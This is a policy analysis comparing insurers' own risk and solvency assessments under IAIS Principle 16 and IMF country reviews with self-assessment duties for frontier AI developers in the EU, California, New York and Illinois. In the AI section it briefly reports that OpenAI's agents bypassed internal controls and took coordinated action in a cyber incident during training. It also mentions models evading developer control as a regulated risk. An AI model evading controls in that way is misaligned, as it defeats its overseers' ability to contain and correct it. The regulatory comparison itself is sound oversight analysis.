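Under Standard 16.10, the supervisor requires a regular ORSA. About 43 authorities (64%) were rated Observed on this standard, 19 (28%) were rated Not Observed, and only five fell in between. This split makes sense, because a country usually either has such a duty or doesn't.

The IAIS says that the experts judged "substance over form" to avoid excessive prescription, so a country should not have failed merely because its assessment had another name or layout. Even so, the experts found authorities that neither required insurers to regularly assess their own risks and solvency nor told them that they expected it. This assessment, the ORSA, had been an international standard for twelve years by the time of the questionnaire.

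Only one authority was graded Not Observed on Principle 16 as a whole, so at least 18 of the 19 that were Not Observed on the central duty got a better grade overall. Those 18 can't have been Observed overall, so they were either Partly or Largely Observed. Most were probably Partly Observed, because Largely Observed allows only minor shortcomings. Nineteen authorities were Partly Observed overall, enough to include all 18. Outsiders can't check this because the country grades are confidential.

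The difference arises partly because the lowest grade is only for countries that have made no substantive progress. A country whose insurers must have investment, underwriting and liquidity policies has made progress on Principle 16, even if no insurer there has ever written an ORSA.

According to the IAIS, the peer review attaches "equal importance to each standard", even though Standards 16.11 to 16.14 presuppose the assessment that 16.10 requires. A country that met none of these five standards but all eleven others would meet 69% of the standards in Principle 16. It could plausibly be graded Partly Observed, the same as a country where every insurer writes an ORSA but the supervisor reviews most of them badly.

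Authorities that don't require an ORSA may still get some credit on the standards for what one should contain. The IAIS lists 16.9, 16.10, 16.11 and 16.15 as the standards on which over 20% of authorities were graded Not Observed. If the list is complete, no more than 13 authorities got that grade on any of Standards 16.12 to 16.14, compared with 19 on 16.10. So on each of these three standards, at least six authorities without an ORSA duty avoided the lowest grade. Perhaps their other rules require stress tests or financial projections. These are useful to a supervisor, but an insurer can produce them without judging whether its own risk management is adequate.

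The review's executive summary lists six standards on which members may need more support. Standard 16.10 is not among them, as the summary ranks standards by their level of observance and 16.10 had a relatively high share of Observed grades. Someone who reads only the summary will learn that 70% of authorities did well, but not that 19 do not require the assessment. If states graded each other on a self-assessment duty for frontier AI developers, they could avoid this omission by publishing a separate grade for the duty itself.

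### What supervisors do with the ORSA

The IAIS also asked open-ended questions about practice and published examples without naming the countries. It chose examples that other supervisors might learn from, so they probably show better practice than average.

Many authorities said they review insurers' risk frameworks every year. Some use the ORSA reports to decide which insurers to watch more closely. In North America, one use of the ORSA is to help calculate a numerical score for an insurer's risk and impact. An authority in the Offshore and Caribbean region checks whether insurers use their ORSA results to inform their strategy, and meets the chief risk officers of its most important insurers once a year.

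Several supervisors have ways to deal with insurers that choose convenient stress tests. One in Western Europe compares the scenarios and the severity of the stresses across insurers with similar businesses and looks for outliers. Another in Western Europe prescribes scenarios for interest rates, share prices, property values and credit spreads. A supervisor in Asia and Oceania requires every insurer to carry out a reverse stress test, which is stricter than Principle 16.

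Supervisors also differ on how far ahead an insurer should look. The usual period is three to five years. One Western European jurisdiction requires insurers with long-term guarantees to look 10 to 15 years ahead. It also requires climate scenarios of 15 to 30 years where climate risk is material to the insurer.

In two cases, supervisors acted on what they found. An authority in Asia and Oceania imposed extra capital requirements on insurers with significant weaknesses in governance, risk culture and risk management. One in Western Europe barred an insurer from paying a dividend because it had not sufficiently explained its capital adequacy and liquidity. The fault in the second case was in the insurer's account of its own position, which an ORSA is supposed to provide. The IAIS does not report how often supervisors take such measures.

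### A comparison with reinsurance

Only 7% of authorities were rated fully Observed on Principle 16, which the IAIS attributes partly to the principle's length. A second IAIS review, *Peer review of reinsurance and other forms of risk transfer* (2026), can be used to test this explanation because it applies the same method to ICP 13, which has only six standards.

| | Principle 16 (2024) | ICP 13 (2026) |
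|---|---|---|
| Authorities | 67 | 80 |
| Standards | 16 | 6 |
| Graded questions | 55 | 36 |
| Observed | 5 (7%) | 27 (34%) |
| Largely Observed | 42 (63%) | 41 (51%) |
| Partly Observed | 19 (28%) | 11 (14%) |
| Not Observed | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) |
| Latest revision of the text graded | 2019 | 2017 |

Most authorities had only five standards to meet under ICP 13. The sixth, Standard 13.6, covers the transfer of insurance risk to investors in the capital markets. It was Not Applicable to 72.5% of the authorities, either because they prohibit such deals or because nobody in their market has made one. All the others were rated Observed or Largely Observed on it.

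On each of those five, between 50% and 63% of authorities were rated Observed. If the results had been unrelated, about 6% would have been rated Observed on all five, but 34% were. Length therefore makes the top grade rarer by much less than multiplying the five rates suggests.

An authority cannot be rated Observed overall on a principle without meeting its hardest standard. For ICP 16 this was 16.15, on recovery, which about 14 authorities met. Five of those 14, or about one in three, also met every other standard in the principle. For ICP 13 the hardest standards were 13.4 and 13.5, and 40 authorities met each. Of the 40 that met 13.5, on liquidity, 27, or about two in three, also met all the others.

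A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose half the authorities had met 16.15, as with the hardest reinsurance standards, and about a third of those had still met everything else. About 18% would then have been Observed on Principle 16. On this estimate, a little over half of the gap between 34% and 7% comes from having to meet the other standards, and the rest comes from 16.15, which was new and which few countries had implemented. The first part reflects the difficulty of Standard 16.9, which was nearly as hard as 16.15, as well as the number of standards.

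Authorities also did better on reinsurance when the top two grades are combined, with 85% receiving one of them, compared with 70% on Principle 16. The rule that every standard must be Observed applies only to the top grade, so this gap suggests a real difference. Supervisors have probably had longer to get used to the reinsurance rules, and checking a reinsurance programme may also be easier than judging an insurer's whole view of its risks.

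The two groups of authorities only partly overlapped. According to the lists of participants, 45 authorities took part in both reviews, none of them an American state. A more favourable mix of countries is unlikely to explain the better results on reinsurance, because authorities from outside both the Financial Stability Board and the OECD did worse than the others in both reviews, and their share of the group rose from 51% in the earlier review to 59% in the later one.

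The reinsurance review also found weaknesses that affect the ORSA. In some jurisdictions, insurers' ORSAs did not fully reflect the features of their reinsurance or the risk of reinsurer default. When an insurer buys reinsurance abroad, Standard 13.4 expects its supervisor to consider how the reinsurer is supervised in its home country. About 30% of authorities were rated Partly Observed or Not Observed on this standard. The IAIS found that some relied mainly on the insurer's own assessment of the risk and looked at the foreign supervision only when they already had concerns.

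### France

The IMF's *France* (2025) is a detailed FSAP assessment of insurance supervision as of December 2024. It covers ComFrame, as France was then home to eight IAIGs. The IMF had last graded French insurance supervision in 2013, because its 2019 FSAP included only a focused review.

France was rated Observed on 15 of the 24 principles, Largely Observed on eight and Partly Observed on one. Principle 16 was rated Largely Observed, but not because of any problem with the ORSA. Under Solvency II, French insurers must assess themselves regularly and also without delay after any significant change in their risk profile, which the IAIS only recommends. The supervisor, the Autorité de Contrôle Prudentiel et de Résolution (ACPR), receives a separate ORSA from every insurer and every group. It has a tool for checking that each report addresses all the requirements, and it uses the reports to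 spot emerging risks.

The IMF marked France down mostly for missing written rules and listed seven gaps against the ComFrame standards. For example, no French or European rule explicitly required a group to have its risk framework independently reviewed at least every three years. Groups also did not have to stress-test their combined exposures. The assessors acknowledged that groups might already do some of these things and thought further guidance could easily fix the shortcomings.

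The assessors noted that no rule required the liquidity report that ComFrame describes. They saw "ample evidence" that supervisors focused on liquidity risk and obtained the same information in other ways, but still listed the missing rule as a gap.

The gap on recovery planning was larger. French law required a recovery plan only from insurers and groups with assets above €50 billion. An IAIG with €30 billion in assets and $12 billion in premiums would therefore need a plan under ComFrame but not under French law.

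The IMF recommended that the ACPR review its rules for IAIGs against ComFrame, require liquidity risk management plans, and extend recovery planning to all IAIGs. It also asked the ACPR to review regularly whether other significant insurers needed recovery plans.

### The United Kingdom

Three years earlier, the IMF's *United Kingdom* (2022) had given the same grade on Principle 16 for similar reasons. The assessors worked from June to November 2021, during the pandemic, and held all their meetings online. They praised British supervisors as leaders in supervisory techniques and graded the country Observed on 17 principles, Largely Observed on six and Partly Observed on one.

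The UK had left the EU but kept Solvency II in its own law. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers' finances, sets broad principles and adds its expectations in published statements and letters to chief executives. This approach did not match ComFrame's detailed standards well. British rules often covered two-thirds or more of what a standard required but did not directly address the rest. The assessors considered these issues insignificant, though they affected a number of standards.

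Outside ComFrame, the IMF found a shortcoming under only one standard. British rules did not explicitly connect an insurer's asset-liability policy with its product development, pricing and investment management, as Standard 16.5 requires. If the IMF had graded Principle 16 without ComFrame, as the IAIS did in its peer review, this omission alone would have kept the United Kingdom from a grade of Observed.

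The IMF also reported that PRA supervisors had over time put less emphasis on the ORSA reports of the largest insurers, because they discussed risk management with those companies throughout the year. The reports were more useful for smaller insurers, which supervisors met less often. The assessors called this interesting and made no recommendation about it. British rules also make the ORSA a prescribed responsibility under a regime that holds individual senior managers to account, so a senior manager is responsible for it as well as the board.

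The assessment did not examine the supervision of insurers outside Solvency II, though the grade does not show this. These insurers made up a quarter of authorised insurers but a very small share of the market.

### Similar rules and different judgements

Because both countries used rules derived from Solvency II, their assessments show how consistently different assessors apply Principle 16.

| Subject | France | United Kingdom |
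|---|---|---|
| Link between asset-liability policy and product design (16.5) | No explicit rule, but no recommendation | Shortfall, with a recommendation |
| Feedback from claims to reinsurance (CF 16.7.b) | Gap | Gap |
| Subsidiaries' freedom to buy their own reinsurance (CF 16.7.c) | Gap | Gap |
| Liquidity report (CF 16.9.d) | Gap | Gap |
| Whether capital can move within the group (CF 16.12.a) | Covered by a European guideline | IMF recommended new guidance |
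| Recovery plans for all IAIGs (CF 16.15.a) | Some groups not covered | Plans not finished |

The results mostly agree, but the French and British assessments differ on 16.5. Both found no explicit rule connecting asset-liability policy with product development and pricing, and both cite a European guideline on underwriting, under which insurers consider investment constraints when they design and price a product. The IMF made no recommendation on the subject for France, while the British assessment counted the missing link as a shortfall. This difference did not affect the overall grade, as both countries had other gaps. In a country with no other gap, it could have determined whether the grade was Observed or Largely Observed.

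Under Principle 16, the IMF marked both countries down mainly for what their rules left out, and it put its criticisms of how supervisors work under other principles. Under ICP 9, on supervisory review, it graded the United Kingdom Largely Observed and found too few on-site inspections. It also found that in some reviews, supervisors read documents and spoke only to senior managers. Whom they speak to matters for the ORSA, because the staff who sell policies and pay claims know whether anyone follows the risk limits it describes.

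In France, the IMF recommended under ICP 9 that the ACPR make sure it supervises smaller insurers closely enough. The IMF also found that the ACPR rarely imposed sanctions, with only two on insurers in 2023, and recommended under ICP 10 that it use its powers more. Judging whether a supervisor challenges insurers' ORSAs in practice therefore requires the findings on ICP 9 and ICP 10 as well as the grade for ICP 16.

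## Whether international grading changes supervision and insurers' conduct

The case for grading countries rests on three claims: grading leads countries to adopt the rules, supervisors then apply them, and insurers become safer as a result. Any of these can be false even if the others are true. A country may pass an ORSA law after a bad assessment, but its supervisor may not read the reports. Even if the supervisor reads every report, insurers may take as much risk as before.

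### Whether grading leads countries to adopt the rules

The IAIS cannot force a country to adopt Standard 16.10, so grading can change the law only through other pressures. A published report may embarrass a government. The IMF can repeat a recommendation in its regular consultations or make it a condition of a loan. Investors may demand higher interest from a country with weak supervision, and foreign companies may use a poor assessment to argue for access to its market.

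The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office has evaluated the FSAP twice. In the first evaluation, *Financial Sector Assessment Program*, a team led by Goldsbrough (2006) studied 25 countries in depth. Fourteen of them changed their financial laws or regulations after their FSAP, and in each case there was some evidence, usually statements by officials, that the FSAP had contributed. The team did not claim that the FSAP had caused the changes. Some reforms had begun before the assessors arrived, and Bulgaria, Romania and Slovenia were also reforming in order to join the European Union.

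The FSAP had most influence inside governments, where officials used it as an expert second opinion in arguments with colleagues or the legislature. It made the most difference where the government was already committed to reform. The IMF's backing may help a supervisor get an ORSA law they have wanted for years, but in a country where nobody wants the law, no one will use the recommendation. Officials in Germany, Ireland and Korea told the team that the FSAP had helped bring about a greater focus on risk in assessing the insurance sector. Of the team's evidence, this is the most relevant to Principle 16, though it dates from before the ORSA became a standard.

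The evidence on IMF loans is weaker. The average number of loan conditions in areas the FSAP covers rose from 3.2 per programme-year in 1995–2000 to 5.4 in 2001–03, but Goldsbrough's team attributed the rise to developments in the borrowers' financial sectors rather than to the FSAP. When the team compared loan conditions with the main FSAP recommendations in seven countries, it found a good match in three and little overlap in two. Loan conditions also apply only to countries that borrow from the IMF.

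Most investors the team interviewed knew little about the reports' contents, and they considered a country's refusal to take part or publish the most significant signal. Statistical studies of the IMF's reports on standards generally found at most a small effect on countries' borrowing costs. For the second evaluation, *IMF Financial Surveillance* (2019), private analysts told Lamdany, Takagi and colleagues that FSAPs were too infrequent and too guarded to be much use for following market risks.

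Countries had published only about two-thirds of the FSAP stability reports completed since 2010. The share was 85% in the 29 jurisdictions where the assessment was then mandatory and 55% elsewhere. A country may publish its graded assessment only if it also publishes the stability report.

### Market access in Brazil

A company that hopes to gain from a recommendation has more reason to read the report than an investor does. In 2013 seven associations representing insurers, reinsurers and brokers from the United States, Bermuda and Japan commented on the IMF's assessment of Brazil in a joint statement, which Insurance Journal printed. They objected to rules requiring Brazilian insurers to place much of their reinsurance with local reinsurers, and to limits on reinsurance between companies of the same group. They complained that Brazil had adopted these rules in 2010 and 2011, only a few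 years after opening its reinsurance market.

The IMF had recommended that Brazil stop limiting reinsurance by the reinsurer's type of licence and supervise it on the basis of risk and capital instead. The associations had opposed the rules for some time, and the assessment let them present a commercial complaint as a request that Brazil comply with international principles. They also had an argument about risk, since a country that keeps its reinsurance at home also keeps more of its catastrophe losses there.

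The statement is evidence that Brazil was under pressure, but not that the pressure had any effect. Even if Brazil later relaxed the rules, a researcher would have to separate the influence of the IMF's assessment from that of domestic politics and the associations' other lobbying. This kind of pressure is also selective, because foreign reinsurers have little reason to campaign for an ORSA. They gain business when a country removes barriers to reinsurance, but an ORSA brings them none and would mean extra work for their local subsidiaries.

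The IAIS peer review gives some idea of how far these pressures have reached. Nineteen of 67 authorities were still rated Not Observed on the ORSA duty twelve years after it became a standard. But some of them may never have had a graded assessment by outsiders, as Lamdany and colleagues counted 46 countries that had never had an FSAP. A fair test of grading would compare countries that received a poor public grade with similar countries that received none. Outsiders cannot make that comparison from the peer review because its results are confidential.

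### Mock compliance

The political economist Andrew Walter (2004), in *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?*, studied how East Asian countries took up international financial standards after the crisis of 1997–98. He identified four points at which compliance can break down, which would look roughly like this for an ORSA:

- Ratification failure: parliament does not pass the law, so insurers have no duty.
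- Regulatory forbearance: the government has the law but chooses not to enforce it, for example by telling the supervisor to leave a struggling state-owned insurer alone.
- Administrative failure: the supervisor lacks the staff or skills to challenge the reports, or its officials take bribes.
- Private sector defection: the insurer changes the date on last year's report and sends it in again.

An assessor can find a ratification failure by reading the country's laws. The other three kinds of failure are much harder to find, and a government accused of forbearance can blame its officials or the companies.

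Walter expected the gap between formal and real compliance to be widest where real compliance is expensive for companies and hard for outsiders to check. A government can then adopt the standard to satisfy investors and the IMF while letting companies carry on as before. In *Governing finance*, Walter later called this "mock" compliance and found varying degrees of it in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand. In *Financial Regulatory Harmonization in East Asia*, Carney (2011) similarly wrote that those involved in corporate governance in the region "generally feign compliance" with international standards.

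Some of Walter's evidence comes from banks. The table compares the capital ratios that countries reported for their main banks with outside ratings of financial strength from the credit-rating agency Moody's. The ratings run from A (best) to E (worst). The international minimum capital ratio was 8%.

| Country | Official average capital ratio, early 2002 | Moody's rating, March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
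| Indonesia | 19.3% | E |
| Thailand | 13.1% | D- |
| Malaysia | 12.6% | D+ |
| United States | 12.4% | B |
| Korea | 10.8% | D- |

Indonesian banks were far better capitalised than American ones by the official figures, yet Moody's gave the Indonesian banks its lowest rating. These figures probably overstated the banks' capital, for instance because banks had not fully recognised their bad loans. But a bank with enough capital can still get a poor rating because of low profits or bad management, so the table does not measure how much of the compliance was mock.

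Walter also found that eight of ten major East Asian economies met the IMF's standard for publishing economic data, which is cheap to follow and easy to check. None had fully adopted international accounting standards, which are costly for companies and hard to check. This supports his view that compliance depends on how much it costs and how hard it is to check, but it is weaker evidence that countries pretend to comply, because a country that has not adopted a standard is not pretending to follow it.

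An ORSA has some of the features that make mock compliance likely. Writing a report costs an insurer much less than holding more capital or turning away profitable business, and a reader may not be able to tell whether the report influenced any decision. But insurers may be less tempted than Asian banks were after the crisis, because a bank that counted its bad loans honestly might have had to admit that it was insolvent. A sound insurer does not run that risk by writing an honest ORSA, and may find the results useful.

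### How the FSAP affected supervisory practice

Both evaluations of the FSAP contain evidence on supervisors' daily work, some of it positive. In 11 of the 25 countries that Goldsbrough's team studied, the authorities began publishing a financial stability report, or including stress tests in one, after their FSAP. Interviews suggested that the FSAP had encouraged better stress testing in a significant number of countries. Other international bodies were promoting the same methods at the time, so the FSAP was one influence among several.

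The assessors usually distinguished between what the law required and what supervisors did. But Goldsbrough found that they often put too little emphasis on how much weak institutions mattered. The reports on the Dominican Republic, Sri Lanka and Tunisia, for example, made it hard to judge how serious the enforcement problems were for the economy. Some other reports stated how many principles a country met without adequately explaining the danger from those it did not meet.

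In Egypt, senior officials wanted to strengthen banking supervision further, but many of their own staff at first saw no need for much more work because the country had received so many "compliant" ratings. Good grades can therefore weaken the case for improvement inside a supervisory agency. The same could happen with Principle 16 in a country rated Largely Observed overall whose supervisor rarely challenges an ORSA.

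The IMF's follow-up was not well suited to detecting such problems. Officials told Lamdany and colleagues that IMF staff asked about the recommendations in the first consultation after an FSAP but usually gave them little attention by the second year. The earlier evaluation had found that staff often went through a checklist of measures without examining whether the underlying weakness remained. A country can satisfy the checklist within a year by issuing an ORSA regulation. It may take several years to see whether its supervisor uses the reports to challenge insurers, and by then the IMF may have stopped asking.

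Later assessments also seem to have less effect than the first. Many officials in the 29 jurisdictions told Lamdany and colleagues that their first FSAP had the most impact and that their own experts had since caught up, partly thanks to what they learned from it. IMF staff were more positive, with over 80% of survey respondents saying that FSAPs added value in assessing stability risks in these jurisdictions, compared with 60% of respondents in the offices of the IMF's executive directors, who represent the member countries. However, the staff were judging their own work, and officials may not like to admit that visitors found something they had missed.

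American officials doubted that they would learn much from an FSAP but still thought it worth doing, if only to ensure that other important countries had one too. An assessment can be useful to other countries even if it changes nothing in the country assessed, provided that it is accurate and they can read it.

### Whether observance makes firms safer

The most direct test of the claim about safety comes from banking, which has its own graded standards, the Basel Core Principles. *Basel Core Principles and Bank Risk* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2010) examined over 3,000 banks in 86 countries to see whether banks were sounder in countries that complied better with the principles.

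They measured soundness with the Z-score, which is higher for safer banks. It adds a bank's average return on assets to its capital as a share of assets, then divides the sum by the standard deviation of the return, a measure of how much profits vary. For example, a bank with an average return of 1%, capital worth 8% of its assets and a standard deviation of 1% has a Z-score of 9, meaning that its return would have to fall nine standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital. If the standard deviation were 3% instead, the Z-score would be 3.

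Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache found no robust association between banks' Z-scores and either the overall compliance index or its components. They also calculated a Z-score for each country's whole banking system, in case compliance reduced the risk of a general crisis, and again found no relationship.

This result counts against the view that better grades reliably mean safer banks, but the study does not settle the reason for it. The principles may make little difference to risk, or they may work when supervisors apply them, with grades that fail to distinguish real compliance from mock compliance. Countries with risky banks may also tighten their supervision because of the risk, which would hide any benefit in a comparison between countries. The Z-score also relies on past profits, so it can make a bank look safe when its steady returns come from a dangerous investment that has not yet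 failed.

No comparable study seems to isolate the effect of Principle 16 on insurers' risk-taking or failures. Such a study would be difficult, partly because insurers rarely fail. Solvency II introduced the ORSA together with new capital rules, so if European insurers became safer afterwards, either change could be the reason. A country that requires an ORSA only from insurers above a certain size, with all other rules the same above and below that threshold, would offer a better test. Researchers could compare insurers just above the threshold with those just below it to see which had cut their dividends, bought more reinsurance or raised capital before the next bad year.

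Even an assessment that identifies a weakness may not prevent a failure if nobody acts on the warning. The Dominican Republic had a banking crisis less than a year after its FSAP. According to Goldsbrough's team, the IMF's regular report on the country and the Executive Board's discussion did not reflect key messages from the FSAP report.

### AIG and the American self-assessment of 2009

The collapse of American International Group (AIG) in September 2008 is a test of what good observance of insurance standards meant at the time. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, counted the federal assistance to AIG among the government's largest investments in a private company since the financial crisis began.

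AIG was a holding company that owned many insurers and other businesses. One of those businesses, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps, contracts under which it would pay the buyer if a bond or loan defaulted. Many of its swaps covered securities backed by American mortgages. When those securities lost value, the buyers could demand cash from AIG as collateral, long before anyone knew the final losses. Some of AIG's life insurers had also lent out their bonds and invested the cash they received in mortgage securities. The borrowers could return the bonds and ask for their cash back, and in 2008 many did.

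American states supervised AIG's insurers. A federal agency for savings banks, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was responsible for the whole group because AIG also owned a savings bank. It did not prevent the group from building up two large commitments, in bond lending and swaps, that could both require cash if mortgage securities fell in value. A supervisor looking only at a life insurer would have seen its bond lending but not the swaps, and could not have known how much cash the rest of the group might soon need.

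The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury, Financial System Supervisors and Regulators Issue Financial Sector Self-Assessment Reviews* (2009) announced that on 31 August 2009, less than a year after the rescue, the American authorities sent the IMF their own reviews of how well they observed the international standards. The NAIC prepared the insurance review, which found "wide observance" of the insurance principles, according to ThinkAdvisor. Digital Insurance's *NAIC* quoted the association's president, Roger Sevigny, as calling American insurance regulation "absolutely consistent with international standards".

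The self-assessment also explained that American supervision focused on the financial condition of the legal entity that sells the policy, which the NAIC considered "paramount". The NAIC called the entity's financial links with the rest of its group critical too, but supervisors covered them through their focus on the entity. This works for a loan from an insurer to its parent, which appears in the insurer's accounts, but much less well for a swap that a sister company has sold to a bank. ComFrame's group-wide supervision now tries to close this kind of gap.

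The IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program* assessment then examined the same system, using information from November 2009 and grading the country as a whole, not individual states. It judged insurance regulation generally thorough and effective. The IMF's *United States* (2010), which published the results, described the insurance sector as resilient in the crisis despite significant stresses. State supervisors could reasonably defend their approach, since AIG's insurers went on paying claims. But federal money supported some of those insurers as well as the parent company, so it is hard to know how they would have managed without it.

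AIG's rescue came before the ORSA standard existed, so it is not evidence that the ORSA fails. The NAIC based its assessment on an IAIS questionnaire of July 2004, the IMF graded the United States against the principles of 2003, and the IAIS adopted Principle 16 only in October 2011. Both assessments came after the rescue, so they cannot have made anyone complacent before it. A later American self-assessment, by the U.S. Treasury (2019) and other authorities, included Principle 16.

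The AIG case does weaken the claim that wide observance means safe insurance groups. Soon after the huge rescue, supervisors could report that they met most of the standards, because much of the danger had built up in a part of the group they did not supervise. An honest group-wide ORSA might have exposed it. A reverse stress test would have started from the group running out of cash, and a fall in the value of mortgage securities would have been one of the more obvious causes to consider. But AIG would have written that ORSA itself, and its managers thought losses on the swaps very unlikely. To change the outcome, a supervisor would have had to understand the swaps well enough to disagree, and then make AIG sell fewer of them while they were still profitable.

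## Existing AI self-assessment duties compared with Principle 16

Frontier AI developers already have some legal duties to assess themselves in the European Union (EU) and California, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Many of these developers also made voluntary promises in Seoul in 2024 and at the White House in September 2026. Some answer a yearly questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7.

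### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

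Article 55 gives little detail on how to do the assessment. That detail is in a Code of Practice from July 2025, which developers can choose to sign to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, but a developer that does not sign has to show its compliance in another way.

Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a developer writes a framework for assessing and accepting risks. The framework must always cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people. The developer must also look for other systemic risks. For each risk, the developer defines tiers, usually by what a model can do, and decides which tiers it will accept.

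The tiers serve much the same purpose as an insurer's risk appetite and limits. For example, a developer might accept a model that can find flaws in small programs but require stronger safeguards for one that can break into a well-defended company network. The developer sets this threshold itself, as an insurer does.

Before releasing a model in the EU, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report with the results of its assessment and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It has to update the report after material changes. The Code goes further here than the graded part of Principle 16, because a new ORSA after a significant change is recommended only in the guidance.

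Under the Code, developers also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their current ones. If a developer expects to reach the next cyber tier in nine months but needs a year to build the new safeguards, the estimate reveals the problem while there is still time to slow down. The continuity analysis in Standard 16.14 is broader, because it covers the insurer's whole business plan and the resources it will need.

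Developers also normally have to bring in independent external evaluators, with exceptions such as when they cannot find qualified ones. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers must file a first report on a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, an update every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

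If the Commission doubts a developer's assessment, it can demand information, evaluate the model itself, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, these powers are the closest match to the supervisor's review in Standard 16.16, but the power to fine is only a few months old and there is little experience of how the AI Office will challenge a developer's judgement.

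### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, have yearly revenue above $500 million.

They must assess catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Standard 16.1 also uses the words "foreseeable" and "material", but the law's scope is much narrower. If a model's bad medical advice killed two people in each of a hundred separate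 incidents, the law would not count that as a catastrophic risk.

A large developer has to produce three kinds of document. One is a public framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which it must review at least once a year. Another is a transparency report, published before or together with each new or substantially modified model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that this report must disclose the results of the risk assessments and any involvement of third-party evaluators. (The same law firm contrasts this with the EU, where developers make similar disclosures directly to regulators.)

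The last is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models. It goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies.

Internal use matters because a model can do harm before its developer releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had bypassed internal controls and taken coordinated action in what it called an unprecedented cyber incident involving the software platform Hugging Face. This happened during training, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026), so an assessment made only just before release would have come too late.

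New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law but assigns oversight to a different kind of authority. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version, signed on 27 March 2026, lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, developers send their safety reports to this office rather than to the Attorney General, as the original bill required.

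The same department supervises insurers and receives their ORSA reports, so from January it will have self-assessments from both insurers and AI developers. Its insurance staff may know little about biological weapons or model training, but they can recognize a report written only to satisfy a regulator.

Illinois goes furthest on outside review. Under SB 315, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's framework requirements. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits, and that Illinois has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. According to a summary of the law by the software distributor Carahsoft, the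 developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General.

The Illinois audit requirement is stricter than ComFrame's independent review, which large insurance groups need only every three years and can assign to an internal body. But the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complies, which is probably not the same as checking whether its risks are acceptable. Suppose a developer's framework calls for extra safeguards once a model succeeds at 60% of a set of hacking tasks. The auditor can check that the developer ran the test and added the safeguards. If the 60% threshold was far too high, the audit may not reveal it.

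Illinois also requires an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, with quarterly summaries to officers and directors. This is useful for a self-assessment because it gives the board information that does not pass through the managers whose decisions are in question. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework must describe how the developer ensures that it follows the framework, and the developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

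The states have less power than the EU to make a developer change its practices. Their attorneys general enforce the laws mainly by seeking civil penalties. In Illinois the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least €15 million. None of the three state laws gives an official a general power to read a self-assessment, find it inadequate and order a better one, as an insurance supervisor can under Standard 16.16, though New York's new office might move toward such a power through its rules.

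### Promises in Seoul and Washington

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the severe risks of their models, to set thresholds above which those risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

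Several of the largest developers, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published a framework around that deadline, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had one. Other signatories published late or not at all. The commitments did not make anyone responsible for grading the frameworks or following up on missing ones. Their main legacy is probably the framework itself, which California, New York and Illinois have made a legal requirement. None of the three states legally requires developers to keep their promise not to deploy a model that exceeds their own threshold.

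On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and a co-founder of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with President Trump. It fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers, which are roughly as follows:

- controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
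- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

The arrangement would look familiar to an insurance supervisor, and it is clearer about board responsibility than any of the state laws. But the accord doesn't provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. One auditor might spend months trying to get a model past its developer's monitoring, while another reads the company's policies and interviews its staff. Both could report that the controls work as intended.

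The board committee also makes the final decision. If it decides that a problem is tolerable, the accord has no public authority that can challenge it. The signatories did accept, in wording quoted by The Western Journal, that lawmakers might one day make the four layers compulsory.

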